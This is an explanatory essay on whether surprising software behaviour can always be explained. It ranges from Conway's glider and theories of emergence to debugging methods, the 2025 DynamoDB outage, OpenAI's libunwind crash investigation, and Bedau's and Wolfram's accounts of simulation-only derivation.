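# Can surprising behaviour in complex software always be explained?

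## What it means to explain a program that surprised its makers

A computer carries out its instructions exactly, yet programs regularly do things their writers did not expect. This happens most often in simulations of many interacting agents, programs produced by artificial evolution, and AI systems that acquire their behaviour through training. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine "has no pretension to originate anything". The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* recounts how Alan Turing, in 1950, turned her remark into a question about whether a machine could surprise him. Machines clearly can surprise us, but it is an open question whether someone who has the program, its inputs and a record of what happened can always explain the surprise afterwards.

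"Explain" has several meanings, and people who disagree about whether surprising behaviour can always be explained often mean different things by the word. A very small program is enough to show the differences.

### The glider

The Game of Life, or Life for short, is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells that change in steps, each by a fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. The Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised it. Every cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Gardner (1970), in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, gave the public the rules:

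- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- Any other live cell dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

All cells change at the same moment. Here is what the rules do to one pattern of five live cells (O) on an otherwise empty board:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
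O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells each have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead cells, one at the left end of the second row and one below the middle of the row of three, have exactly three live neighbours and come alive. Each later step also brings two deaths and two births, so there are still five live cells. At step 4, the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right.

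In Conway's Game of Life, the glider is a pattern that appears to travel across the board, although the cells themselves cannot move. Abbott points out in *Emergence Explained* that the rules only turn single cells on and off, and that they contain no glider algorithm.

Conway wanted rules that would make the fate of a population hard to foresee, so he expected surprises, but he did not expect the glider. LifeWiki's *Glider*, quoting Siobhan Roberts's biography of Conway, reports that in late 1969 his group was following another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, by hand, and had trouble recording even ten steps without mistakes. Everyone in the room knew the rules completely, yet they were surprised at step 69, when Richard Guy, whose job was to keep track of the debris at the edges, called the others over: "there's a piece that's walking!"

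### Four tasks

Prediction means saying what a system will do before it does it. For the glider this is easy once someone has worked through the cycle above. The rules are the same at every cell and every step, so on an empty board the cycle must repeat, and we can tell without computing the boards in between that after four million steps the glider will be a million cells down and a million across. Conway could even prove that no pattern, including those nobody had yet found, can travel diagonally through empty space faster than the glider. The R-pentomino had no such shortcut. Conway had followed it for 460 steps when Gardner's column appeared, and still did not know how it would end. Computers later ran it to step 1,103, where it settles down.

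Reproducing a program's behaviour is easier than explaining it, because it only means running the program again and getting the same result, which requires no understanding. A clerk with graph paper could reproduce the first 460 steps of the R-pentomino without knowing what comes next or noticing that some of the marks were gliders.

A causal explanation identifies the earlier facts that made the difference, so that changing them would have changed the outcome. If the top cell of the glider is removed at step 0, the remaining four cells form an L, which in three steps becomes a "beehive", a ring of six live cells that never changes again. The top cell is therefore a cause of the glider's travelling, even though it dies at the first step. It is the third live neighbour of the dead cell at the left end of the second row, which would not come alive without it.

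A mechanism is an account of the parts, what each does, and how together they produce the behaviour. The glider has a simple one. Between step 0 and step 2, the shape flips over the diagonal from top left to bottom right and moves down one row. The rules only count neighbours, so they treat rows and columns alike. Two steps must therefore have the same effect on the flipped shape as on the original, but with rows and columns exchanged. So the next two steps flip the shape back and move it one column to the right. The two flips cancel, and the two shifts add up to one diagonal move. (Geometers call a flip combined with a shift a glide reflection, and Conway took the name "glider" from that.) Replaying the four steps shows that the glider moves diagonally, while the symmetry argument also gives a reason why it doesn't move straight down.

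With something as small as a glider, a patient person can do all four. In larger systems, it may be possible to do some but not others. Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, imagine an engineer who builds a face scanner out of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers called weights. It recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at city hall. The engineer finds that the different lighting at city hall caused the failure and can retrain the network on the spot, but cannot say how the weights turned a change of light into wrong answers. The engineer therefore has a good causal explanation but no mechanistic one, and whether the failure can be explained depends on which of the two is meant.

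### What a run leaves behind

What people can explain also depends on the information they have. The code is the rules a system runs by, and for a neural network it includes the weights. The environment is everything outside the code that affects a run: inputs, timing, hardware, other programs and random numbers. In Life, the code is the three rules above, and the environment supplies the starting pattern.

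A full trace is a record of every state the system passed through. Programmers rarely keep one. They keep a log, a partial record of whatever they thought would be useful, which can easily leave out what matters. Suppose the log of a Life run holds only the number of live cells at each step. The log for the glider is 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. The log for the "boat", a five-cell shape that never changes, is the same, so a person with only the log cannot tell whether anything moved.

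The final state doesn't help much either, because different boards in Life can lead to the same next board. A single live cell vanishes in one step, and so does any pair, so someone who finds an empty board can't tell which of these was there before. But someone with only the rules and the starting pattern can recover the full trace by recomputing every board in order.

That recovery is a replay, and it works only when the run is repeatable, meaning that the same code with the same recorded inputs, timing and random seed passes through the same states again. The seed matters because most programs calculate their random-looking numbers from this one starting number instead of using real chance, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A Life board filled "at random" is therefore repeatable if somebody wrote down the seed. Timing is harder to reproduce. Life requires all cells to change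 at once, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* also describes automata whose cells update at different moments. If the order depends on which processor finishes first, the environment determines it, and a replay without a record of that order may pass through different states.

### The surprise test

Researchers who build simulated creatures and colonies, a field called artificial life, have a word for behaviour like the glider's: emergence, the appearance of large-scale behaviour from small-scale parts. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that the word had become an excuse. When a bank's accounting program does something odd, the programmer sighs and starts debugging. When a society of simulated agents does something odd, the researcher may write it up as emergent and never look for the cause. They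 proposed a test with three conditions:

1. Design: the designer built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
2. Observation: the observer knows the design fully, but describes the behaviour of the whole running system in a language L2.
3. Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between them is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

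The glider fits well because L1 describes cells and counts of neighbours, L2 describes an object that travels, and Guy already knew L1 when the object startled him. Ronald and colleagues also pass Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells. It repaints each cell it lands on, turning left if the cell was black and right if it was white. After wandering for a long time, it begins to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends for ever in one direction. They fail a robot that follows walls by combining two simpler behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, because anyone who knows those two can easily work out the third. The robot's designer had called the wall-following emergent, since nothing in the robot senses whether it is keeping an equal distance from the wall.

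In simulated flocking, three steering rules (keep your distance, match your neighbours' heading, stay close to them) make a crowd of simulated birds flow around an obstacle and join up again. Ronald and colleagues consider this behaviour emergent when it was new, in 1987, but doubt that it still is, because computer graphics has made it commonplace.

Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, object to defining emergence by surprise. They argue that a scientific property cannot depend on an observer's ignorance. If it did, a glider would be emergent only the first time someone saw one, and not even then if a friend had told them what to expect. Abbott likewise thinks an observer's surprise has little to do with how one should understand nature. Stepney and colleagues ask for novelty instead, meaning that the language for the whole system must use concepts that the language for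 the parts lacks. The greater the distance between the two languages, the stronger the emergence, and one might measure that distance by how far each description compresses. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, had already tried to reconcile two rival conceptions of emergence by treating both as cases of detection, and their definition explicitly includes the observer.

The objection seems right as a point about definitions, since nothing about the glider changed in 1969 except that people knew about it. It is a weaker objection to using the test as a warning sign, and Ronald and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They wrote that humans are easily surprised, as any novice magician knows, so we should ask how long the surprise lasts and how hard the observer must work to get from L1 to L2. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, develop this idea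 with another imagined machine, a cleaning robot whose behaviour evolved by simulated selection. The robot picks up 72% of the rubbish and the client is delighted, but its designer can offer only partial descriptions and guesses about how the sensors, motors and control program manage it. If the client wants a different job done, the designer can only evolve the robot again. The designer is surprised every time they think about the machine, even while it works as intended.

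How hard it is to connect a program's rules to its behaviour is a much better question than whether the behaviour surprised anyone. For the glider in the Game of Life, that connection has been worked out in full. Steinhart (2012), in *Ontology in the Game of Life*, builds the glider using only grid points, times and live-or-dead values. A glider needs five live cells in the right shape, and it has to last over time. He therefore builds it as a chain of such patterns, in which Life's rule produces each pattern from the one before and the chain passes through a cycle of four shapes.

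How quickly surprise fades is a less reliable guide, as the flocking case shows. Ronald and colleagues say the surprise went away because the technique became widespread. That means people got used to it, which they can do without understanding it any better.

### Three grades of limit

When somebody fails to get across the gap, the failure can be of very different kinds.

A practical limit is an obstacle that more time, money, memory or better records would remove. For example, the fate of the R-pentomino was unknown in 1970 only because computing further steps took so much labour, and faster machines later removed that obstacle.

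A human limit applies to any explainer with a person's memory and lifespan, but not to every possible explainer. For example, running a Game of Life board of a million cells for a million steps produces a full trace of a trillion cell states. The trace fits on an ordinary hard disk, and a computer can search it in minutes, but a person reading one state per second would need more than thirty thousand years.

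An absolute limit is one that no finite explainer could overcome, whatever its records and resources. Life has a limit of this kind too. Its patterns can act as a general-purpose computer, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no general algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. This result rules out only a prediction method that works for every pattern. If a particular pattern has already died out, its history is finite and anyone can run it again.

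### Four positions

People who think about surprising software divide, roughly, over which of these limits they expect to meet:

- Every surprise can be traced, because the code, the environment and a good enough record of the run always contain its causes.
- Some behaviour follows from the code and yet nobody can derive it except by running the program, which is what Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls weak emergence.
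- The explanation lies at a higher level of description, among gliders and flocks, and a list of cell states will not supply it however complete the list is.
- Some programs have no explanation that a person could grasp, even with every record in hand.

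## The view that every surprise can be traced to its causes

The case for tracing surprises rests on the fact that a running program's current state, its code and any input from outside together determine its next state. The state is the contents of the program's memory and the place it has reached in its code. If a program did something surprising at noon, a state just before noon led to it, and an earlier state led to that one, back to the moment the program started. This is true even if the program depends on timing or random numbers, because these can be recorded like any other input. Someone with the code and a complete record of the inputs could therefore rebuild every state and look for the place where the run departed from what the programmers expected.

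People who hold this view don't have to claim that anyone could have predicted the surprise. The glider in Conway's Game of Life startled Richard Guy before it was explained. Proponents would debug a society of simulated agents the same way they would debug a bank's accounting program, since both are code.

### Why "it emerged" is not an answer

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes the habit of ending the search for causes too early. He accepts the statement that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, because quantum electrodynamics is a detailed, checkable model of those interactions. He objects when people offer "emergence" as the explanation itself. Someone who learns that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon can make no new predictions. The usual definition fits everything bigger than a quark, so the word rules out almost nothing. He suggests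 replacing "emergent" with "magic" to see whether the sentence conveys any less.

"The glider is emergent", for example, gives neither its speed nor its direction, whereas the account of its flips and shifts gives both.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* answers that the word "emergence" does carry information, namely that the whole has properties its parts lack. That is true and can be useful. An engineer who has reason to think that a network jam is emergent knows not to look for one broken machine. But this only narrows the search for the cause. Yudkowsky is right about people who stop at calling something emergent, but his argument doesn't establish that a search will always succeed, which depends on the methods people have for searching.

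### Recording a run and playing it again

A full trace is usually too big to keep. If a processor core executes three billion instructions a second and a recorder saves eight bytes for each, the record grows by about two million gigabytes a day. Record and replay avoids this by saving only what the program could not have computed itself: keystrokes, network messages, clock readings, random numbers, and the order in which the program switched between its threads (strands of work that run side by side). The engineer feeds these back to the same code at the same points, and can then stop the replay anywhere, go back, and inspect values that nobody logged at the time.

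*Debugging in an Asynchronous World* describes a modest version that the developers built into their own product by storing some of its internal events. They used it to drive several machines through a synchronised series of actions to reproduce difficult interactions between them.

The method fails if nobody had switched the recorder on. Recording also takes more computing resources when threads on several processors share memory, since any of them may change a value at any instant. Some recorders therefore make the threads take turns on one processor, which slows the program down and may stop the bug from happening. If a server wasn't recorded, the replay includes only the messages it sent. Even with a perfect replay, somebody still has to find the steps that mattered.

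### Finding the lines that mattered

Program slicing, which the computer scientist Mark Weiser introduced around 1980, removes the parts of a program that cannot have affected a given result. The inputs to the method are the program, a line in it and a variable whose value on that line looks wrong. The output is the set of lines that could have influenced that value. Take a small shop program:

```
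1  price  = input
2  count  = input
3  colour = input
4  total  = price * count
5  if count > 10:
6      total = total - 5
7  print colour
8  print total
```

Suppose the total on line 8 is wrong. Lines 4 and 6 set it, line 5 controls whether line 6 runs, and those lines use the price and count from lines 1 and 2. The slice is therefore lines 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and the programmer can ignore colour.

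Weiser's slice allows for every possible run. Later researchers added the dynamic slice, which covers a single recorded run and is usually much shorter, but it can miss a mistake that stops a line from running. Suppose the shop meant the discount to start above 3 items, but the programmer typed 10. A customer buys four items and complains that the discount is missing. Because line 6 never ran, the dynamic slice for the total contains only lines 1, 2 and 4, and leaves out the mistake on line 5. Weiser's original slice does contain line 5, but in a large program it may also contain thousands of lines that didn't cause the problem, because a slicing tool has to keep every line whose influence it cannot exclude, and no method can always find the smallest slice.

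Amy Ko and her adviser Brad Myers built the Whyline, a tool for finding out why a program did or didn't do something. Ko's *Asking and Answering Questions about the Causes of Software Behavior* describes how she first watched developers at work. They began with a question about what the program had done, then had to guess which code was responsible and check the guess. Only 10–20% of their attempts produced a valid explanation. With the Whyline, they could pick a "why did" or "why didn't" question about the program's output from a menu, and the tool would search the code and the recorded run for the answer.

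One of Ko's examples is a Pac-Man game in Alice, a programming language for building 3D worlds. When Pac doesn't change size as the programmer expected, she asks why. The tool finds the instruction that would have resized him, checks whether it ran, and works back to find that it was blocked because the variable `isEaten` was true. If the instruction had run, the tool would have reported that the question rested on a false assumption. If no run could reach the instruction, the tool would have shown that instead.

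Ko tested three versions of the tool, one for Alice, one for Java and one for users of a word processor. In controlled experiments, people finished debugging tasks 20–800% faster with the tool than without it, and success rates rose by 20–200%. The largest speedup was in Alice, where debugging time fell by nearly a factor of eight. People using the Java version succeeded about three times as often as those using an ordinary debugger.

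These effects are large, and they suggest that much of the difficulty of explaining programs comes from poor tools. But the Whyline needs a recorded run and a user who asks about the right thing. If the user asks about an intermediate step that came before the fault, the answer traces backwards from that step, away from the fault. The tool can also show only that `isEaten` was true, so the programmer has to decide whether it should have been.

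### Finding the part of the input that mattered

Delta debugging, the work of the computer scientist Andreas Zeller, doesn't look inside the program at all. It needs an input that makes the program fail and an automatic test for the failure, and it returns a smaller input that still makes the program fail. Suppose a drawing program crashes on a file of eight commands and, although nobody knows it yet, the crash needs commands 3 and 6 together. Throwing away half the file at a time gets nowhere, because neither half crashes. Zeller's procedure then cuts the file into smaller pieces and tries each piece alone, and after that everything except each piece:

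| Commands tried | Result | What the procedure does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4; 5–8 | no crash | cuts the file into quarters |
| 1, 2; 3, 4; 5, 6; 7, 8 | no crash | tries leaving out one quarter at a time |
| 3–8 | crash | drops 1 and 2 for good |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | no crash | puts 5 and 6 back |
| 3–6 | crash | drops 7 and 8 |
| 3; 4; 5; 6 | no crash | tries leaving out one command at a time |
| 4, 5, 6 | no crash | puts 3 back |
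| 3, 5, 6 | crash | drops 4 |
| 3, 6 | crash | drops 5, and stops |

The procedure can stop because it has already tried commands 3 and 6 on their own. The search took sixteen tests, whereas trying every smaller selection of commands would have taken 254. In 2002 Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt reported using the procedure on a crash in the Mozilla web browser. It cut 95 recorded user actions to 3, and 896 lines of a web page to the one line responsible.

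The result is a causal explanation in the strict sense, since removing either remaining command prevents the crash. It does not describe a mechanism, because it does not explain why the two commands clash. It also may not be the smallest input that crashes the program, since a quite different selection might do so with fewer commands. The procedure goes wrong when the same input crashes the program only sometimes, or when the test counts a different crash as the one under study.

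### Putting events on several machines in order

Programs that run on many machines add a further difficulty, because the machines' clocks disagree slightly. Sorting log entries by their timestamps can put an effect before its cause. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order, "happens before", that does without clocks:

- If two events occur on the same machine, the one that occurs first happens before the other.
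- Sending a message happens before receiving it.
- If A happens before B, and B happens before C, then A happens before C.

Suppose machine A saves a file and then sends machine B a message, and B deletes something on receiving it. The save happened before the deletion, whatever the clocks show. If no such chain of steps and messages connects two events, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other through the recorded messages. This rules out an event on machine C, which exchanged no messages with A or B, as a cause of the deletion.

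To do this, an engineer needs logs from every machine and a way to match each message's sending with its receipt. *Reasons why bugs might feel "impossible"*, which sorts about 400 replies from programmers on Twitter, includes the common case where the logs have no identifier linking the two and people spend hours matching lines by eye. Events can also influence each other by a route nobody logged, such as a phone call between two operators. Lamport's order shows only which events could have influenced which others. Concurrent events that touch the same data deserve special attention, because their order may differ from one run to the next. Programmers call a bug that depends on this order a race condition, and one caused the best-known outage of 2025.

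### The DynamoDB outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing, and many of its services depend on its database service, DynamoDB. To reach DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the numerical address of a server. On the night of 19 October 2025, the lookup for DynamoDB in AWS's northern Virginia region stopped returning any address. AWS describes the failure in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

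Two kinds of program looked after the directory entries. A Planner regularly wrote a new plan, a list of servers with the share of traffic each should get. Three Enactors, in separate data centre zones so that a local failure could not stop all of them, each took the latest plan and applied it to one DynamoDB address after another. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. Here is how two of them, A and B, brought the service down:

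1. Enactor A checked its plan, found it newer, and began. It then met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B took one of the newest, applied it quickly to every address, and started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same time, Enactor A reached the main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. The check it had made at the start was out of date by then.
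5. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was many generations old. That plan was now the live one, so every server address disappeared from the directory entry.
6. With the active plan gone, the system was in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another, and people had to repair it by hand.

The trouble began at 11:48 PM. Engineers had identified the directory entries as the source by 12:38 AM and restored them by 2:25 AM. AWS published its account three days after the outage, without saying when anyone had worked out the race condition.

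In a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard says that, from outside, the failure looked like a successful lookup that returned zero addresses. The system stored the history of its plans, but its designers had named every directory record with a long machine-generated identifier. Howard says that this was sound computer science, but that it slowed down the tired people who had to read those identifiers that night.

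AWS's account gives both a causal explanation and a mechanism. If Enactor A had repeated its check in the same indivisible step as the write, the old plan could not have replaced the new one. If the clean-up had spared whichever plan was live, the address would still have led somewhere. But the account leaves open the questions Gergely asks in *What caused the large AWS outage?* about why one Enactor was so slow and whether the same race had happened before. The summary of Howard's talk attributes the delay to trouble acquiring locks, which an Enactor uses to keep the others off an address while it works, but doesn't settle why the trouble was so unusual. Any causal history stops somewhere, and this one goes back far enough for AWS to know what to repair.

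### What engineers call emergent

DynamoDB was back at 2:25 AM, but EC2, AWS's server-rental service, did not recover with it. An EC2 management program holds a lease on every physical server and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. The leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all, and there were so many that renewals timed out before they could finish. Each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines at 4:14 AM. The leases were back by 5:28 AM. The same renewals worked once there were fewer of them at a time, so nobody had to repair a broken part.

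In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Mogul defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that people cannot easily predict from the behaviour of the components. According to student reviews in *11/3 Reviews* (Gomez, 2009), his examples include London's Millennium Footbridge and the Ethernet capture effect. Walkers on the bridge adjusted their steps to a slight sway and so made it worse. On early Ethernet networks, many machines shared one cable. When two transmitted at once, both stopped and waited a random time before trying again. A machine's waits tended to get longer each time it failed, but became short again once it got through. The winner of one collision would therefore probably win the next, and could keep the cable to itself.

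Engineers can explain both cases completely. Mogul defines emergence by whether behaviour can be predicted from the parts, and he warned readers not to deny that something is emergent just because they can now explain it. He wanted researchers to classify such failures and their typical causes, and to develop ways to detect and diagnose them. All of this is consistent with the view that every surprise can be traced to its causes.

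Some readers thought the word "emergent" added nothing. Gomez objected that an ant has no view of the colony, whereas the architect of a software system generally sees the whole of it, so an architect who fails to foresee its behaviour has just built a buggy system. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, concludes that Mogul's cases are probably "just unexpected" rather than emergent, though he allows that it may help to treat them as a separate kind of failure. Gomez seems right that the causes are ordinary, but it is harder to accept that an architect sees the whole of a system the size of AWS. *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response*, a study of incidents at web companies, starts from the observation that no engineer's model of such a system is complete and no two engineers' models are identical.

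### Where tracing gets stuck

Early in 2026, engineers at OpenAI found crashes that looked impossible. When a function finishes, the processor reads the address of the next instruction from a region of memory called the stack. In some of these crashes the entry for that address was empty, and in others the pointer to the stack was off by eight bytes, which ordinary code cannot cause. Bronson (2026) recalls in *Core dump epidemiology* that every hypothesis had strong evidence against it. InfoQ's *OpenAI Fixes 18-Year-Old GNU libunwind Bug by Treating Crash Debugging Like Epidemiology* (2026) reports that the search took weeks.

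Searching the logs didn't work because the crash had damaged the information that the program wrote to them. But the team had a year of core dumps, which are snapshots of the program's memory at the moment of each crash. There were too many to read by hand, so they had ChatGPT write a script that sorted them all. The crashes immediately fell into two groups. There were two unrelated bugs, and the team had been ruling out the right explanation of each because of evidence from the other.

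All the shifted pointers came from a single physical machine whose processor was making errors. The empty entries came from an error in GNU libunwind, a widely used library that helps a program abandon a task when something goes wrong. For the length of one instruction, roughly a hundred picoseconds, the library left data it still needed where the operating system could overwrite it. A timer interrupted the program about every hundredth of a second. The team doubted that so short a gap could matter until they calculated how often it would cause a crash. Each time the code ran, the chance of an interruption landing in the gap was 10⁻¹⁰ divided by 10⁻², or one in a hundred million. But an overloaded machine ran this code about ten thousand times a second, so it would crash about once every ten thousand seconds, a little under three hours. The error was more than eighteen years old, but it showed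 up only after OpenAI changed its timer code earlier that year so that each interruption overwrote more of the stack.

This case strongly supports the view that surprises can be traced to their causes. The team overcame two of the most common obstacles, missing records and records too large to read. It found the missing facts in the core dumps, and after the repair it changed its logging so that the same hardware fault would be visible in the logs. There were too many dumps for a person to read one by one, so the team used a script.

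Bugs that vanish under observation look more troubling. One programmer quoted in *Reasons why bugs might feel "impossible"* had copied text two bytes too long for its space. Compiling the program for debugging happened to add spare room, and the crash stopped. A race can also disappear because a debugger, or even one extra print statement, changes the timing. *Debugging in an Asynchronous World* warns that tracing everything will probably distort the results for this reason, and advises keeping the trace in memory and writing it to disk at low priority. This is still a practical limit, because an engineer can run the program inside a simulated computer whose clock stops while the observer records what the program is doing. That is slow, and the bug has to occur again in the simulation.

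Sometimes the evidence exists but the people who need it can't see it. *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* describes an incident in which a small share of the requests to a website vanished. The engineers who responded had limited access to the logs of the load balancer, the device that spreads requests over the servers, and their own monitors showed no errors. A network engineer with better access found that a newly added routing rule had somehow reactivated an old one, which pointed to a server that no longer existed. Removing both rules stopped the errors, which gave the engineers a causal explanation. But they never agreed on why one rule had affected the other, when the two should have been independent. Finding out would have taken more testing, and systems like this one receive hundreds of updates a day, so they keep changing while people study them. With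 time, access and a frozen copy of the system, engineers could overcome this obstacle.

Computers constantly overwrite their memory, and what remains often fits several different pasts, as an empty board in the Game of Life does. There must therefore be many past failures that nobody will ever be able to explain. This limit is practical, because a recorder could have saved the missing facts. It is defensible to claim that good enough records would let people trace every surprise, but it is false that the records they actually have let them do so.

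OpenAI's team never managed to reproduce the error from its faulty machine, even after several weeks of stress tests, though the crashes stopped once they took the machine out of service. Replaying the recorded inputs on a sound processor would not have reproduced it either, because replay assumes that the hardware follows the code, and the faulty processor did not. A full trace would show a number changing when no instruction had changed it, and engineers would have to study the chip to find out why. Some devices generate random numbers from quantum noise, and on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, no earlier fact determines which number comes up. That would be an absolute limit on tracing causes, but a narrow one, because an engineer can record the number as it arrives and trace everything the program did with it.

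## The view that some behaviour can be derived only by running the program

People disagree about how much of a program's surprising behaviour anyone could have worked out before the run. Some hold that the only way to learn what certain programs will do is to go through their steps, either in the program itself or in a copy of it. The philosopher Mark Bedau built his account of emergence on this idea, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram developed a closely related one about computation in general.

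### Bedau's definition

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers a system S made up of small parts, a rule D for how the parts change from one moment to the next, and a large-scale state P that consists only of the states of the parts. Bedau calls P weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state, anything that enters the system later, and the outcomes of any chance events. Simulating means applying the rule repeatedly, feeding in the external conditions as they come, and checking at each step whether P has appeared.

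The words "can be derived" separate weak emergence from strong emergence, the idea that some wholes have causal powers that don't come from their parts. Bedau finds that idea "uncomfortably like magic". The words "only by simulation" exclude behaviour that can be predicted without simulating every step. A glider's movement on an empty board is therefore not weakly emergent, because working through one cycle gives its position at every later step.

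Bedau's main example is the R-pentomino. Some patterns in Life go on adding live cells for ever, such as the "glider guns" that keep emitting new gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the R-pentomino is one of them is to run it, and after 1,103 steps it turns out not to be. (Bedau writes that the result fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. That is true of the debris, but six gliders have escaped and keep travelling. The number of live cells stays at 116.)

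Not every automaton behaves like this. In one that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and live cells never die. A single live cell grows into a square with sides of 2n + 1 cells after n steps, so nobody needs to run the automaton to know its later state. In another, 2-2 Life, both birth and survival require exactly two live neighbours. Almost every starting pattern grows into a chaotic mass that spreads over the board. People who have watched a few runs can safely predict that the next one will spread too, but they learned this by observation rather than deriving it from the rule. To find out which cells will be alive, they have to run the automaton.

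Bedau later changed the wording twice. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002, often cited as 2003), he requires P to be a kind of property that a single part cannot have, and to be "derivable from all of S's micro facts but only by simulation". He also allows for degrees of emergence. It is weaker if a shortcut exists in principle but people have to simulate in practice, and stronger if even simulation would be unfeasible or endless.

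Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, speaks of explanation instead of derivation. An explanation is generative if it correctly shows how events produce one another over time. It is incompressible if no shorter explanation is "true, complete, accurate, and can avoid crawling the causal web" (quoted in Thorén and Gerlee, 2010, *Weak Emergence and Complexity*). Crawling the causal web means following the small-scale causes one after another. Bedau considered this version essentially equivalent to his earlier definition.

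### A fact about the system

Ronald and colleagues made emergence depend on an observer's surprise. Bedau wanted a definition that doesn't mention observers, so his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, just as 97 was prime before anyone tried to divide it. If someone discovered a shortcut for predicting the R-pentomino's fate, that would show its fate had never been weakly emergent. Bedau also imagines a calculator with unlimited speed and no human weaknesses. It would finish long before we did, but it would still have to go through the steps.

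It is very hard to show that no shortcut exists. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof for the R-pentomino and that there may not be one. He relies instead on empirical support, which he thinks is plentiful. It is reasonable to believe him about the R-pentomino, which people have studied for decades, but his claim remains a conjecture that a mathematician could refute. For a new simulation, the lack of a known shortcut is much weaker evidence of weak emergence, because often nobody has looked for one.

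### How a simulation explains

Bedau argues that behaviour that can be derived only by simulation still has an explanation, because the simulation goes through the same local causes that produce the behaviour. He imagines an irregular heap of Life patterns that happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders, although it contains no glider gun. The only explanation for the six gliders is the combined history of the cells involved, which a simulation supplies in full. He concedes that such explanations are full of accidental detail, can be too long for anyone to survey, and can hide a simpler explanation where one exists.

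Simulations also let people experiment. Bedau describes a model by Norman Packard in which simulated creatures search a grid for food and reproduce if they find enough. Their genes determine how they react to what they sense. Bedau and his co-author Seymour added a gene that sets how often a creature's offspring mutate. They expected evolution to favour a middle rate, because too little mutation leaves a population stuck with the strategies it has, while too much destroys the good ones.

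When selection acted on the new gene, mutation rates fell until they clustered between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred. In control runs, where the gene drifted at random, the rates changed with no clear direction. In another run, the experimenters scrambled the behavioural genes of every living creature at step 333,333. Uneaten food piled up and mutation rates rose sharply. Once the creatures were good at finding food again, the rates fell.

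The program contains no rule about a best mutation rate, and Bedau believes that nobody could have derived this behaviour without simulating it. Yet comparing runs gives a good causal explanation, since changing the need for new strategies changed the rate. *Computational Models of Emergent Properties* (2008) argues that computational models can plausibly explain particular cases, but denies that they shed light on what emergence is in general.

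### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome in fewer steps than the process takes. Bedau equates this property with weak emergence.

Wolfram worked mostly with automata simpler than Life, consisting of a single row of black and white cells. Each new row goes below the last, and a cell's colour depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly over it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives black or white for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. Wolfram sorted them into four classes by the patterns they produce, for which Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, gives these examples:

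| Class | What the rows settle into | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one uniform colour | rule 250 |
| 2 | a simple repeating pattern | rule 108 |
| 3 | apparent randomness | rule 90 |
| 4 | a mixture of order and randomness | rule 110 |

Classes 1 and 2 are easy to predict, but Wolfram claims that the behaviour of classes 3 and 4 can be derived only by running the program. He bases this on a conjecture that every process that isn't obviously simple can carry out any computation a computer can. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 can, but the conjecture remains unproved.

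A pattern can look random and still be computable without running every step. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. Algebra that Wolfram knew shows that a cell at step 1,024 is black if exactly one of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black. That single comparison replaces more than half a million cell updates. The same shortcut works at every step whose number is a power of two.

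None of the 256 rules is literally irreducible, if that means that no method can reach the result in fewer steps. A cell's colour two rows down depends on five cells, which have only 32 combinations of colours. Someone can write out the result for all 32 once and then use the list to move down two rows at a time, which halves the number of steps for every rule. A more sensible claim is that no shortcut saves a growing share of the work as the run gets longer.

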